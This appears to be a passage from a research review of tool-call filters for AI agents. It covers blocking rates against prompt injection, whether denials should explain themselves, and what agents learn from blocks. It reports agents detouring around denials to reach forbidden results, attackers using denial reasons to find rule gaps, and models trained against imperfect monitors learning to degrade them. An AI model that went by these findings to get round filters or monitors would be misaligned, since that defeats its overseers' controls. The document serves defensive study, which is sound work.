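The strict filter clearly stopped attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In 560 of the 949 runs, the agent worked in an office environment where no attack succeeded even without a filter. There the strict filter blocked 85% of the calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%, with no benefit. With the lighter filter, attacks fell from 45 to 30, which could be chance.

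In a repeat on the other 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict filter and 5 only with it. For the lighter filter, the figures were 29 and 22, so almost as many new attacks seem to have succeeded with it as it prevented. Ray explains that blocking one action can lead the agent onto a different path, where another attack succeeds.

Ray treats these new attacks as proof that blocks change what the agent does next. This is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence than they look. On the same 389 tasks, the number of successful attacks without any filter fell from 45 in the first experiment to 38 in the repeat. At least seven outcomes therefore changed with no filter involved, and some of the 5 and 22 new attacks may also come from variation between runs. Comparing two unfiltered runs of each task in the same way would show how many.

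The reruns also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed list can be a poor guide to its performance as a filter. On AgentDojo's banking instructions, a judge with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for the 3-billion-parameter judge. As a filter on the banking tasks, the larger judge blocked up to 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9. The smaller judge stopped all 12, because its threshold made it block 91% of calls. Ray therefore asks developers to report whether the agent can see blocks, and to publish paired reruns along with error rates.

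### What changes when the filter gives a reason

LEANGUARD, the filter with computer-checked decision logic, can return a bare denial, which indicates only that the call did not run. It can also return an explained denial, which adds the rules the call failed and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Sankar and colleagues compared the two in their τ²-bench experiment with simulated customers.

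| Result over all models | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went through properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations reduced pointless repetition and helped agents meet the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer first. The overall gain in task success could be due to chance. Four of the five models improved, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, but the largest model fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Explanations probably didn't cause this drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model completed only with bare denials, the run with explanations never received a denial.

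Successful corrections also cannot account for the whole gain. Agents that received explanations with their denials completed 28 more tasks, but the number of completed tasks that included a corrected action rose by only 10. The other 18 may reflect fewer wasted calls, or just different conversations with the simulated customers.

Some denied actions can't be fixed, even with a perfect explanation of the denial. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what the agent should have done next. In 344 of them, about a fifth, the agent should have dropped the action because it was already done or the policy never allowed it. In the rest, the agent should have used a different tool (534), completed an earlier step first (298), changed the values in the call (252), or obtained the customer's approval (185).

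The ShiftGuard benchmark tests what agents do when they should not retry. Zheng and colleagues showed four small open models a block that followed a dangerous change to a record, such as a failed validation, and counted how often the models proposed the same write again. The test included 1,839 such blocks for each kind of notice.

| Notice to the agent | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
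| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the reduction in retries came from showing the current record and stating that a safety condition had failed. Naming the specific condition reduced retries by another 3.6 points, less than the 5 points the team had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The models differed widely. Llama-3.2-3B retried after 86.7% of blocks when it was shown the current record and a notice about only the version. Its rate fell to 13.3% when the notice mentioned a failed condition.

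The guard could stop these retries anyway, so a better notice mainly left it with fewer to stop. Every retry in the test was unsafe, so the result doesn't show whether a clear notice also discourages safe retries. LEANGUARD's results suggest that a clear notice doesn't have to, because corrected calls became more common as blocked calls became rarer.

### The dispute over explaining denials

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaPermit* that a filter should explain its blocks. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note from an attacker named Eve persuades the agent to pay Eve instead. The filter blocks the payment and replies that the recipient doesn't match Alice's request. The agent can then pay Bob. Without an explanation, it might give up on the refund or try to pay Eve again.

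One study tested three kinds of denial on 70 tasks with attacks. The agent completed 42 tasks when denials gave a full reason, 37 when they gave a generic message and 35 when they were silent. Among runs with at least one denial, 56% had another when the agent received a full reason, compared with 70% for generic messages and 77% for silent denials. Two attacks succeeded with silent denials, and none succeeded with either kind of message.

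One argument against telling the agent why a call was blocked is that an attacker who influences the agent can use each reason to narrow down where the rule ends. *Causality Laundering* (2026) adds that a denial can itself reveal protected information, even though the blocked call never ran. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, therefore hide the filter's decisions from the model. In their system, a language model plans the tool calls, and separate software checks and runs them. If the filter blocks a call, the model learns only that a step failed, so it can't tell a forbidden action from a broken tool. They cite tests in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour got past all 12 defences studied.

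Neither side has tested the other's main claim. Guerin and Guerin measured speed and completed queries, not whether hiding denials stops attacks. Ma and colleagues used attack texts written in advance, which couldn't be adapted to what a denial reveals. None of these attacks succeeded when denials gave full reasons, but that doesn't show that giving reasons is safe against an attacker who adapts.

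After an ordinary fault, an agent should look for another way to do the job, as Guerin and Guerin's system does automatically. If a filter hides its denials so that the agent can't distinguish them from faults, the agent will also look for another way to do something forbidden. The filter checks each new attempt, but repeated attempts make the agent more likely to find any gap in the filter's rules.

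In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same failed call, presented sometimes as a denial and sometimes as a fault, in 43 scenarios where the filter's rules left a gap. Without advice on how to continue, the agents mostly distinguished the two. But tool developers often add a sentence to error messages that suggests another way to continue. When such a sentence appeared next to a denial, the share of runs in which the agent brought about the forbidden result rose from 3–30% to 46–100% for seven of the nine models. The advice was honest and would have been right after a fault, and no attacker was involved.

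A reason tells the agent why an action is forbidden, while recovery advice tells it how to carry on, a distinction often missed in this dispute. When the software removed recovery advice from denials but left it in fault messages, the rate of forbidden results in high-risk scenarios fell from 63% to 18% on the four models tested. When the filter also kept a record of the results it had denied, however the agent tried to reach them, the rate fell to zero in these tests. Agents still recovered from 82% of real faults, compared with 83% without any defence.

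LEANGUARD's hints also suggest a next step, but one that satisfies the rule, such as asking the customer. The filter then checks the new call against the same policy. Such a hint is much safer than general advice to try something else, provided the policy covers the other ways to get the same result.

How much a reason helps an attacker also depends on the type of rule. Ray's payment assistant can't exceed its daily limit even when it knows the exact amount. A model that estimates how dangerous an action looks has no exact limit, and a detailed reason could help an attacker find the cases it gets wrong. It seems sensible to explain exact rules fully and to give only a general reason when a model made the decision. *FORK* (2026) likewise makes limited disclosure one of its filter's goals, along with fewer successful attacks, useful work and safe recovery after a rejection.

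Telling the agent why a call was blocked may not end the repetition either. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a filter that blocked 50 calls in a row and kept returning advice to ask the user for confirmation. The filter's judge had access to the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so it couldn't detect that its advice was having no effect. MENTOR instead suggests an exact call that the rules would allow, either a corrected version of the blocked one or a step that has to come first.

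Sankar and colleagues tried something similar after their experiment ended. A search program found a corrected call for 88 of the 252 denials that different values could have fixed, and proved that the policy allowed each corrected call, usually within a few milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

Other designs limit retries, because an imperfect filter might miss any new violation the agent proposes. The filter in *OSGuard* (2026) gives brief reasons for a block and allows a fixed number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also allows a limited number, after which its filter blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses different messages for calls the agent should revise and tasks it should abandon, which would suit the one in five LEANGUARD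 denials where no correction was appropriate.

### Adapting within a task and learning in training

An agent that reads a denial and then asks the customer for confirmation has adapted to the filter, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. It starts the next task with no memory of the block unless the software around it has saved one. The experiments by Ray, Sankar and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Lian and colleagues all examined this kind of adaptation, because they tested models that had finished training.

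Training can make an agent's response to a block permanent. If the agent earns reward while a filter is active, training strengthens whatever it did before and after blocks in the successful runs. The agent may learn to ask for permission more often, or to rely on the filter to catch its mistakes, as some of the simulated spacecraft did. If the filter has gaps, the agent may also learn behaviour that the filter fails to detect.

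Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models trained against imperfect monitors can learn to lower the monitors' accuracy. This is a reason for concern, but only indirect evidence about tool-call filters. The experiments used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the monitors assessed its answers during training instead of blocking tool calls.

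The results from robotics don't transfer directly either. A language-model agent can read why the filter stopped it, and it already has some concept of permission. Both could help it learn the rule, but also where enforcement is weak.

Researchers could directly test what agents learn from blocks by training copies of one model on the same tasks: one without a filter, one with unexplained denials and one with explained denials. They would then test each copy with the filter on, with it off, and with a different filter that enforces the same policy but has different gaps. An agent that had learned the policy should do about equally well in all three tests. One that depended on the filter would do worse with it off, and one that had learned the original filter's gaps would be blocked more often by the new filter.
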